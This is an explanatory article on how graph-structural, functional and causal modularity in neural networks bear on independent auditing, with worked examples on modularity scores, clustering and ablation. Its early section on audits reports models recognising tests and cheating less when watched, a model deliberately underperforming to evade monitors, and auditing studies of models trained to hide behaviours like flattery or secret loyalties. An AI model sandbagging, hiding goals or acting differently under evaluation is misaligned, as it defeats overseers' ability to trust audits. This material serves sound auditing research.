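# Which kind of modularity would make an AI system easier to audit

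## What an auditor needs from a system's parts

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that people can treat as units. A mechanic can test a car's brakes without taking the engine apart, and auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) systems would similarly like to check each part and combine the results into a conclusion about the whole. Researchers use "modular" for several different properties, so whether auditors can work this way depends on which property is meant and on whether anyone can build AI systems that have the useful one. Here, a module is a part of a system that has a stated boundary and that someone treats as a unit. An interface is everything through which one module can affect another.

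### How a neural network works

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large arithmetical functions built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights stay the same while the network runs, but the activations change with every input.

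Developers set a network's weights by training, not by hand. They start from random weights and choose a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones on a batch of examples. They then compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss (new weight = old weight − step size × gradient) and repeats this many times on fresh examples. Only the loss guides these changes, so if two quite different jobs end up sharing the same neurons and the loss is low, nothing in plain gradient descent moves them to separate neurons.

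Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude use a design called the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each one. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) gave researchers a common way to describe what happens to that list. It treats the list as a shared channel, the residual stream, which runs through the whole network. Each layer reads from the channel, computes something, and adds the result back in. An attention layer has "heads" that move information between tokens. In the notation of a 2026 review of that paper, this layer turns the channel's contents x₀ into x₁ = x₀ + Σ h(x₀), where h(x₀) is the contribution of one head. A layer of ordinary neurons, m, then adds its own output to give x₂ = x₁ + m(x₁).

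Layers only add to the residual stream, so any later layer can read what an early layer writes unless a layer in between cancels it out. In practice, layers may communicate through only a small part of the stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read. A subspace is a set of directions in a layer's activity. These directions need not line up with single neurons, so an auditor who inspected the network neuron by neuron could miss such a connection.

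### Audits, and the trouble with testing behaviour

In an audit, someone who need not trust a system's developer examines the system to establish whether a stated claim about it is true. This standard is hard to meet. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR access to the model over the internet, including its raw written reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. To its credit, METR disclosed all of this at the top of its post, but a reader still has to trust OpenAI for some of the inputs and for what it allowed METR to publish.

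Evaluators mostly study a model's behaviour, giving it tasks and scoring what it does. No set of tests covers every input, so a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances may never come up. A newer problem is that the model may behave differently because it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. This recognition can appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its activations.

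This is a current issue for the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report it published in November for two new models, lists among its headline findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only in September. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Greater awareness of being tested does not by itself mean worse behaviour outside the test. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals linked recognising a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little to no estimate of which way those choices went, or how far. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some indication from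 a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. peralice gave the model a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut, then added one line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only moved the rate from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, picked because a change was likely to show there, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, an evaluator whose test was that easy to recognise would have underestimated the cheating by a factor of about five.

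OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its own tests does not establish reliability across settings. When OpenAI staff instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI concluded that the field needs auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

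Auditors do have other tools, and in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well those tools work. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to disclose it, which gave 56 models. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

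With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did less well. They helped somewhat on the easier models, but one tool, which pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

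The test was easier because the agent knew that there was something to find, but Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator would probably do better. The more basic problem is how to interpret a search that finds nothing. Suppose that half of all models had a hidden behaviour, and that an auditor caught 58% of those and never raised a false alarm. A model that passed would still have about a 30% chance of having one (0.42 / 1.42). Developers often claim that some behaviour is absent, and searching the whole model from outside is a weak way to establish that.

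### Why engineers split systems into parts

Modular auditing is meant to allow independent verification, which means establishing a claim about one module without examining the inside of the others. Software engineers have long wanted something similar. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) listed the ability to study a system "one module at a time" among the expected benefits of modular programming, along with faster development and easier changes. He argued that splitting up a program delivers these benefits only if it is split in the right places.

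Parnas's example was a program that makes an index. It takes lines of text, produces every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end ("the red car", "red car the", "car the red"), and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. Parnas thought most programmers would draw a flowchart and make each step a module: input, shifting, alphabetising, output. These modules all work on the same tables in memory, so the code in each depends on how the input module packs characters into them. If the programmer changes the packing, every module has to change.

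In Parnas's preferred alternative, a single storage module contains all the code that depends on how the lines are stored in memory. The rest of the program calls a function to get, for example, the third character of the second word of line 40, and never accesses the tables directly. Changing how the characters are packed then affects only that module. Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the others behind an interface that reveals as little as possible.

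The same choice determines how much an auditor has to read. To understand the output module in the flowchart design, an auditor must also partly understand the alphabetiser, the shifter and the input module. Parnas judged that his own design avoided this, but he called this judgment subjective, and the evidence in the paper is one small program that a good programmer could write in a week or two.

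He remarked in passing that the two designs could be identical once assembled into a running program, and would then differ only in the representations people use to document, change and understand it. This matters a lot for neural networks because gradient descent produces only the running program, so an auditor who receives a trained network gets no second representation showing the boundaries between modules. The residual stream also looks uncomfortably like the shared tables of the flowchart design, as every layer reads from and writes to one common store.

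Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described the parts of complex systems by how strongly they interact, which also works for systems without a designer. His examples included molecules, organisms and economies. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In such a system, it is approximately true that each subsystem behaves independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

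Simon illustrated this with a building that exchanges no heat with the outside. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of difference in temperature. This rate is large for neighbours in the same room and at most a small number ε for cubicles separated by a room wall. If the temperatures start out uneven, after several hours the cubicles within each room are at roughly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's behaviour.

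An auditor would want systems like that, where one reading summarizes everything behind a wall. One reading is enough for heat because small leaks have small effects. But a signal that means "approved" can be as weak as a small leak and still determine what another part of the system does.

Simon also used a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain how complex systems could evolve. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each, and whenever the phone rings, the unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and then joins them, so he loses little work when interrupted. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Auditors face a similar problem because developers keep releasing new models. If the findings about unchanged modules still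 hold after an update, the auditor only has to redo the rest.

### Four requirements for independent verification

An AI agent that pays a company's bills might have three modules: a planner that picks the bills to pay, a checker that confirms a manager has approved them, and a payer that sends the money. An auditor needs four things to establish, one module at a time, that the agent never pays a bill without a manager's approval.

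An auditor needs to be able to tell where each module begins and ends. In ordinary software the source code shows this, but in a trained network someone has to identify the neurons, weights or subspaces that belong to the module. If the boundary is wrong or unknown, an auditor might clear the group of neurons that the developer labels "checker" while neurons elsewhere in the network make some of the approval decisions.

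An auditor also needs the interface between parts to be complete, including any channels that nobody meant to build. Otherwise, the auditor might read every message the planner sends to the payer and overlook a shared file in which the planner can mark bills as approved.

The auditor also needs a claim about one part to hold when other parts change. For example, an auditor might show that the checker rejects every forged approval that the current planner passes on. If the developer then retrains the planner, the new one might pass on forgeries that the checker accepts. Engineers often guard against this with a contract, which states what a module guarantees, given what it may assume about its inputs.

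Finally, the auditor needs a rule for combining claims about individual parts, because what is true of each part may not be true of the whole. Without such a rule, an auditor might confirm that each of an agent's two payment components sends at most $10,000 a day and wrongly certify that limit for the whole agent, which can send $20,000.

All four depend on the claim being audited. An auditor who only cares about the daily limit can ignore how the planner chooses bills, as long as the payers enforce their limits whatever the planner sends them. The same network could therefore be easy to audit part by part for one claim and impossible to audit that way for another.

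### Three meanings of "modular"

Researchers who call a network modular may mean any of three properties. Graph-structural modularity means that units have more or stronger connections within groups than between them. Functional modularity means that different parts do different jobs. Causal modularity means that someone can change or override one part's mechanism without changing the others' mechanisms.

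## Modularity as dense connections within groups

Graph-structural modularity is the easiest of the three properties to measure, because measuring it requires only a list of units and the strength of the connections between them. Network scientists developed the main modularity scores for social and biological networks, and AI researchers later borrowed them.

### Scoring a division into groups

Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced the most popular score, Q. Their algorithms would split any network into groups, even a completely random one, so they needed a way to tell good splits from bad ones. Counting the connections that stay inside groups is not enough, because a single group containing everything keeps all of them inside. Q therefore subtracts the share that would fall inside each group by chance:

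Q = Σ_c [L_c/L − (d_c/2L)²]

The sum runs over the groups c. L is the number of connections in the network, and L_c is the number with both ends in group c. d_c is the number of connection ends attached to units in group c, so a connection inside the group counts twice. Cutting every connection in half and rejoining the ends at random would give each new connection a probability of about (d_c/2L)² of having both ends in c. When connections differ in strength, sums of strengths replace the counts.

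A single group containing the whole network has a Q of 0, and m equal groups with no connections between them have a Q of 1 − 1/m. Newman and Girvan reported typical values of 0.3 to 0.7 for networks with strong communities. One of their tests used friendships that Wayne Zachary had recorded in a karate club before a dispute split it. Dividing the friendship network in two gave a Q of around 0.4, and one version of their method put every member on the side they later took.

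Another score is the normalised cut, or n-cut, for which lower is better. It is calculated by dividing the total strength of the connections that leave each group by d_c, then adding up these fractions over all k groups. The n-cut divided by k is the average share of a group's connection strength that crosses its boundary. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) explains that without the division by d_c, the lowest-scoring split would often separate a single unit from everything else.

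Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best n-cut in general, so researchers approximate the best cut with spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of connection strengths between units, and let D be a matrix with each unit's total strength on its diagonal. The algorithm finds the k eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹A with the smallest eigenvalues (I is the identity matrix, and an eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks). Each eigenvector has one entry per unit, and strongly connected units tend to have similar entries. The algorithm uses each unit's k entries as its coordinates and groups units that lie close together. The method uses ordinary linear algebra, but von Luxburg warns that the resulting cut isn't guaranteed to be close to the best one.

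### Two networks that compute the same function

Network 1 has four inputs, two hidden units h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x3 + x4, and two outputs yA = h1 and yB = h2. To keep the arithmetic simple, the units only add. There are six connections of strength 1, and the natural groups are {x1, x2, h1, yA} and {x3, x4, h2, yB}. Each group contains 3 of the 6 connections and 6 of the 12 ends, so

Q = 2 × [3/6 − (6/12)²] = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5

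Nothing crosses between the groups, so the n-cut is 0.

Network 2 replaces the hidden units with two mixtures of them:

g1 = (h1 + h2)/√2 = (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4)/√2
g2 = (h1 − h2)/√2 = (x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)/√2

Its outputs are yA = (g1 + g2)/√2 and yB = (g1 − g2)/√2. Substituting gives yA = x1 + x2 and yB = x3 + x4, exactly as before. But each hidden unit now connects to all four inputs and both outputs, which makes 12 connections, all of strength 1/√2. Because they are equal, each can count as 1. With g1 and g2 in the places of h1 and h2, each of the old groups contains 3 of the 12 connections and 12 of the 24 ends:

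Q = 2 × [3/12 − (12/24)²] = 2 × 0 = 0

No other grouping does better. A group with a hidden units and b inputs or outputs has ab internal connections and 6a + 2b ends, so it contributes

ab/12 − ((6a + 2b)/24)² = −(3a − b)²/144

which is never above zero. The best n-cut for two groups is 1, meaning that on average half of a group's connection strength leaves it.

An auditor could confirm that x3 never affects yA in Network 1 by looking at the wiring. In Network 2, x3 also has no effect on yA, because the two routes between them cancel out, but an auditor couldn't tell this from either score.

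### What trained networks score

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues asked whether ordinary training produces clusters without anyone aiming for them. The paper replaced an earlier one, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which used the same basic method. Both studied image classifiers that are tiny by today's standards.

They turned each network into a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. This discards the sign of each weight and each neuron's bias, the constant it adds. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node was a whole channel (the output of one filter), and the strength of a connection was the sum of the absolute values in the piece of filter that links two channels. They then used spectral clustering to divide the graph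 into 12 groups.

Any uneven set of weights will split to some degree, so a low n-cut by itself is weak evidence of modularity. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered every shuffled copy too. The table gives some of their averages over five training runs, all for networks with up to 90% of their weights pruned (deleted). Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, and an L1 penalty pushes weights towards zero.

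| Network and data | Extra training method | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layers, handwritten digits | none | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain layers, handwritten digits | dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain layers, handwritten digits | L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | none | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
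| Larger convolutional, small photographs | none | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, small photographs | dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The plain networks trained without a penalty on their weights were reliably more modular than their shuffled versions, but not very modular in absolute terms. An n-cut of 8.35 over 12 groups means that about 70% of a typical group's connection strength leaves the group. The 2020 paper, which used 4 groups and 320 shuffles, found that 43% to 52% of connection strength left the group, and called its networks "still rather monolithic".

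The convolutional results are mixed, and some of the scores look like artefacts. Networks trained with L2, another penalty on large weights, occasionally had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had become disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks until the score rose, because they felt the low score did not reflect the bulk of the network. That seems reasonable, but it means someone had to look at the clusters before trusting the score.

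They also scored six well-known classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, though sometimes the difference was very small. ResNet-50 scored 4.125 against 4.185 for its shuffled copies, and Inception-V3 scored 2.906 against 2.938. Inception's low n-cut probably comes from its hand-designed architecture, since its shuffled copies score almost the same.

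There is decent evidence that the clusters are related to learning. On random images that a plain network could not learn, training did not change the n-cut, and pruned networks scored the same as their shuffles. When the random set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout beat every shuffle. Another test used pictures of two digits side by side, labelled with the last digit of their sum, so a network could process the halves separately before combining them. These networks beat their shuffles by 0.72, compared with 0.11 when both halves showed the same digit. But training on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines gave an n-cut between those from training on either alone, when it should have been lower than both if different regions specialised in different types of image.

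### Rescaling, units and activity

Multiplying all the weights of a network by the same number changes neither score, because both are ratios. But the scores can change if someone multiplies the weights into a single neuron by 10 and divides the weights out of it by 10. The network still computes the same function, provided that the neuron only adds its inputs or also sets negative sums to zero.

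Suppose a developer does this to g1 in Network 2, and does the reverse to g2. In units of 1/√2, the connections into g1 now have a total strength of 40 and those out of it 0.2, while g2 has 0.4 coming in and 20 going out. The total is 60.6. Put the four inputs with g1 in one group and g2 with the two outputs in another. Only 0.6 crosses the boundary, and

Q = 60/60.6 − (80.6/121.2)² − (40.6/121.2)² ≈ 0.44

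The n-cut is about 0.02. A network in which no grouping scored above 0 now looks strongly modular, but the new groups are meaningless because both outputs still depend on both hidden units. An auditor who does not trust the developer therefore can't rely on a raw score alone.

Filan and colleagues acknowledged that such rescaling does not make a network more modular "in any real sense". When they trained networks with a penalty to encourage clustering, they adjusted each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias after every step so that their squares summed to 2, and changed its outgoing weights to compensate. This undoes the trick above, but Networks 1 and 2 already meet this condition, so they still score 0.5 and 0.

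That difference comes from the choice of units, and how much the choice matters depends on the part of the model. The mixing in Network 2 works because its hidden units only add, and it would generally fail for neurons that turn negative numbers into zero. The scores could be defended as reflecting a real difference in wiring, since removing a hidden unit has different effects in the two networks. But layers only add to a transformer's residual stream, so there is no special reason to treat its individual coordinates as the right units.

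Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures connections through the residual stream in a way that avoids both problems. If W is the matrix with which one component writes to the stream and R the matrix with which a later component reads from it, their coupling is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rescaling either matrix cancels out, and so does rotating the stream's coordinates. For single neurons, C is just how closely the direction of writing lines up with the direction of reading. Applied to the examples, with the hidden layer as a two-dimensional stream, C is 1 between x1 and yA and 0 between x3 and yA in both networks. A graph built from these couplings has a Q of 0.5 either way.

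Wang computed such maps for seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2, a model from 2019, the attention heads form communities. One community contains all five heads known to help the model copy text from earlier in its input, and ablating (removing) that community reduced this copying ability by 94.7%. So at least one group found from weights alone corresponds to something the model does. But C leaves out how strong a signal is, and Wang notes that the map shows which connections the weights permit, not what signals pass along them.

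All of these scores share that limitation. A neuron with a bias of −1,000 may never activate on any realistic input, yet its connections count in full. Weak connections can also have large effects. Adding a connection of strength 0.01 from x1 to h2 in Network 1 lowers Q only from 0.5 to 0.498, but if x1 can reach 10,000, the new connection can shift yB by 100.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) offered a partial reply in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They built graphs from activity as well as weights, connecting neurons by how closely their activations rose and fell together over a set of images. They then compared each cluster within a layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. Removing a cluster was disproportionately likely to hurt accuracy, though the average loss was not always larger than for the random groups. Neurons in a cluster also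 responded more consistently to shared features of the input. This held even for clusters found from weights alone, so the weights carry some information about activity. However, correlation is a poor measure of influence, because two groups can be active together just because they receive the same inputs.

### Small groups and rival groupings

Maximising Q can also merge groups that a person would keep apart. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, give the example of 30 clusters arranged in a ring. Each cluster has five units, all connected to one another, and a single connection links it to the next cluster. Treating each cluster as a group gives Q = 0.876, but merging neighbouring clusters in pairs raises Q to 0.888.

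This happens because Q compares the number of connections between two groups with the number expected by chance, d₁d₂/2L. In the ring, each cluster has 22 connection ends and L is 330, so the expected number between any two clusters is 22 × 22/660 ≈ 0.73. Neighboring clusters share one connection, so merging them raises Q. Fortunato and Barthélemy show that even well-separated groups can be merged this way if they have fewer than about √(L/2) internal connections. In a network with a billion equal connections, the threshold would be about 22,000, so a small, dangerous component could be merged into a large, unremarkable group.

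This limit doesn't affect every network. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, used the same sort of clusters but spread each one's outside connections thinly over all the others, and found that merging clusters never raises Q. Neural networks before pruning have dense connections of varying strength, so they may be less affected than the ring. Adding an adjustable resolution to Q is less promising. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) found that maximizing the adjusted score still tends to merge small groups and split large ones, and that avoiding both at once seems basically impossible. The n-cut avoids the issue by having the researcher choose the number of groups, but that choice also affects the result. With 2 groups instead of 12, none of Filan and colleagues' networks was significantly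 more clusterable than its shuffled versions.

Even when the best grouping is the sensible one, many others may score almost as well. Good and colleagues showed that with k similar, sparsely connected groups, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k². For 20 groups that is 0.005, and there are at least 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) ways to combine groups like this. On three real metabolic networks, high-scoring groupings differed even in the composition of the largest groups. Two auditors could therefore run the same software on the same network and get different modules.

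High values of Q are also hard to interpret. The maximum tends to rise with the size of the network, and random networks have a maximum above zero because chance fluctuations look like structure, so a positive value alone is weak evidence. This applies to *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which proposes a new language-model architecture and reports that positive modularity appears in the model's weights during training. Peixoto (2021) argues that researchers should generally use inferential methods instead, which separate structure from randomness statistically. Filan and colleagues' shuffles are a simple step in that direction.

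### What an auditor could use

These scores can be computed without running the model, so they can't be skewed by unrepresentative test data or by a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. They can also be quick to compute. Wang's full map takes 15 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 and 11 minutes for the 6.9-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. These advantages make the scores attractive for deciding where to look first.

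They are much less useful as a basis for independent verification. The module boundaries depend on the choice of units, and there may be thousands of alternatives about as good. With Q, a module's boundary can also move when the developer changes another part of the system. In a ring of 20 five-unit clusters, Q is higher when each cluster is its own module than when neighbouring clusters are merged. Adding ten more clusters reverses this, although nothing inside the original 20 has changed. This makes it harder for an auditor to reuse last year's findings about unchanged modules.

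An auditor can read the interface between two groups from the weights, which list every connection between them. If there are none and the groups share no inputs, the auditor knows without running any tests that neither group can affect the other on any input. Even weak crossing connections remove this guarantee, and those in the trained networks above are not weak. The auditor then needs to know how large the signals on these connections can get and what the receiving group does with them, and neither Q nor the n-cut contains that information.

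Neither score measures what any group computes, so neither gives an auditor a local claim or a rule for combining claims. An auditor could correctly identify every cluster in the bill-paying agent and still not know which one checks for the manager's approval.

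## Modularity as division of labour

Most people who call a system modular probably mean functional modularity, the division of labour between parts. It could provide the local claims that wiring scores lack, but it is harder to define, because a part can "do a job" in several senses, not all of which help with an audit.

### What a part works on and what it can draw on

The philosopher Jerry Fodor shaped much of this discussion with *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), a book about which parts of the human mind work like separate devices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes his nine features of modular systems, which include speed, automatic operation and characteristic ways of breaking down. Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of them to an appreciable degree.

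Two of the nine matter most for audits. Domain specificity means that a system handles only a narrow range of problems. Informational encapsulation means that a system can use only its inputs and its own stored information while it works. The standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal to people who have measured them, so the knowledge that they are equal apparently doesn't reach the part of the mind that judges length.

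Fodor's modules typically had both features, but a system can have either one alone. A tax adviser answers only tax questions but can use anything he knows. A student in an exam room may face questions on any subject but can use only the question paper and her memory.

The checker in the bill-paying agent shows why an auditor needs encapsulation. Suppose the checker deals only with approvals but can also read the planner's notes. Its domain specificity helps an auditor decide which part to examine, but its verdict on an approval may depend on those notes. An auditor who tests it on 10,000 approvals with ordinary notes therefore learns little about what it does when the notes are strange. An encapsulated checker would treat the same approval the same way whatever the planner had written, so the auditor would have fewer circumstances to consider.

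If everything a system reads counted as an input, every system would be encapsulated. A developer could use the same loophole to declare the planner's notes part of the checker's interface. The interface would then be complete, but the auditor would have to understand the planner's notes to check the checker.

Encapsulation can also hold in the short run and fail in the long run. Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies between cultures, and some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune, so years of experience may shape a process that knowledge can't influence in the moment. The problem is worse in neural networks, because training can change a part in response to what the rest of the network does, even if that part is encapsulated whenever the network runs.

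### Evidence that a part does a job

The weakest evidence is selective response, where a part is active during task A and quiet during task B. For a single neuron, researchers can compare how much its activity varies during each task:

(Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B)

This measure is 1 for a neuron that varies only during A, and −1 for one that varies only during B. But a part can respond to something without the system using that response. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) uses two neuroscientists' example of a car's speedometer, which tracks the car's speed but does nothing to move it.

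Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found a clear case of this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained small networks to report either motion or colour from noisy evidence about both, with a signal telling them which to report. In each network's activity, they identified the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the colour evidence. These directions accounted for about 77% of the variation in the motion evidence and 76% in the colour evidence, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

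Grouping neurons by what they respond to can also produce different modules from grouping them by how they affect the output. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tried both on small networks. Different measures of response usually gave similar groups, as did different measures of effect, but the groups based on response had little in common with those based on effect.

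Ablation is stronger evidence because it tests whether the network needs the part. If removing a part harms performance on task A but not on task B, then A depends on the part in some way that B doesn't. Still, both tasks might use the part, and B might just be easy enough that the network can do it after the part is removed.

In a double dissociation, removing one part harms task A but spares task B, and removing another part does the reverse. This answers the objection that B is simply the sturdier task, because if it were, no removal would harm B alone. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic medical example, in which damage to Broca's area in the brain impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

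Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, applied this logic to individual weights. They froze a trained network and learned a mask (a yes-or-no choice for every weight) that kept only the weights needed for one task. In one experiment the network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. With the mask for the first pair, it got all the first sums right and 1% of the second sums, which is chance level. With the mask inverted to keep only the other weights, it got 20% of the first sums and 94% of the second. A recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself at each time step, separated the two tasks even more cleanly, getting 2% of the first sums and 100% of the second with the inverted mask. So the networks had learned two adders when one would have been enough, and an auditor who had checked one would still have to check the other.

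Csordás and colleagues studied weights rather than neurons because several computations can share a neuron, which then does little more than carry signals. They found weights that an image classifier needed for only one class of image. The neuron clusters that Hod and colleagues examined were less specialised by class, since their responses were not reliably more consistent with respect to the class label than those of random groups.

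### Removing a unit or removing a direction

The result can depend entirely on the choice of parts. Networks 1 and 2 compute the same function, but Network 2's hidden units g1 and g2 are mixtures of Network 1's h1 and h2. When the inputs are x1 = x2 = 3 and x3 = x4 = 1, h1 = 6 and h2 = 2, and both networks output yA = 6 and yB = 2.

Setting h1 to zero in Network 1 wipes out yA and leaves yB alone, and setting h2 to zero does the reverse. In Network 2, setting g1 to zero leaves

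yA = g2/√2 = (h1 − h2)/2 = 2
yB = −g2/√2 = (h2 − h1)/2 = −2

and both answers are wrong. Removing g2 makes both outputs (h1 + h2)/2 = 4, which is wrong for both as well.

But an auditor can also remove a direction. Think of (g1, g2) as a point on a plane, and consider the direction u = (1, 1)/√2. The amount of activity along u is (g1 + g2)/√2, which is exactly h1. Subtracting that much of u from the point gives

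g1′ = g1 − h1/√2 = h2/√2
g2′ = g2 − h1/√2 = −h2/√2

and the outputs become yA = (g1′ + g2′)/√2 = 0 and yB = (g1′ − g2′)/√2 = h2 = 2. Only yA is gone. Removing the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, wipes out only yB.

| What is removed | yA | yB |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 |
| h1 in Network 1 | 0 | 2 |
| h2 in Network 1 | 6 | 0 |
| g1 in Network 2 | 2 | −2 |
| g2 in Network 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Direction (1, 1) in Network 2 | 0 | 2 |
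| Direction (1, −1) in Network 2 | 6 | 0 |

Network 2 therefore has a perfect division of labour that no experiment on single units would reveal. It also has a Q of zero, so functional modularity doesn't require graph-structural modularity, at least when the graph's nodes are individual units.

### Looking for such directions in trained networks

Saha and colleagues asked whether trained networks hide their division of labour in the same way. Let h be the list of activations in a layer. They looked for a matrix M that turns h into a new list, Mh, with one block of numbers for task A, one for task B, and a residual block for everything else. They allowed three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last:

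- At the unit level, M may only reorder the neurons, so every part is a group of neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, M may rotate the activity, so the parts are subspaces at right angles to each other. This is all that Network 2 needs.
- At the linear level, M may be any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others, so the subspaces can meet at other angles.

For recurrent networks, they trained M so that a simple linear readout could do task A from the first block and task B from the second. They then ran the network on new trials, setting one block to zero at every time step and converting the result back into ordinary activations. Their double-dissociation score is

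DDI = max(0, min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B))

S_A is the drop in accuracy on task A from removing A's own block, and C_A is the drop on A from removing B's block. S_B and C_B are the corresponding drops for task B. The score is high only if removing each block lowers accuracy a lot on its own task and little on the other. If accuracy is the share of inputs answered exactly right, Network 2 scores about 0 for its units and 1 for its directions.

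The main experiment used networks of 256 units trained on 11 simple tasks from neuroscience. The two tasks tested were responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and saying which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Others used tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1.

| Parts allowed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
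|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at other angles too | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The neuron groups in the table came from ranking neurons by how selectively they responded. For the tanh network, searching for a better grouping raised the score only to 0.08. Someone who looked only at neurons would therefore have wrongly concluded that this network had no division of labour between the two tasks. A plausible reason for the difference is that tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, so its units can mix signals much as Network 2's do.

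These scores are somewhat rough. The linear scores are the best across all the settings that Saha and colleagues tried, which biases them slightly upward. But every rotation is also an allowed linear map, so the best linear score for softplus can't be below 0.73, and the search must have missed the map that achieves it.

The controls are fairly convincing evidence that the split is not just a result of the matrix's flexibility. When the two tasks shared most of their computation, no linear map scored above about 0.05 in either type of network. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps averaged 0.26. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01.

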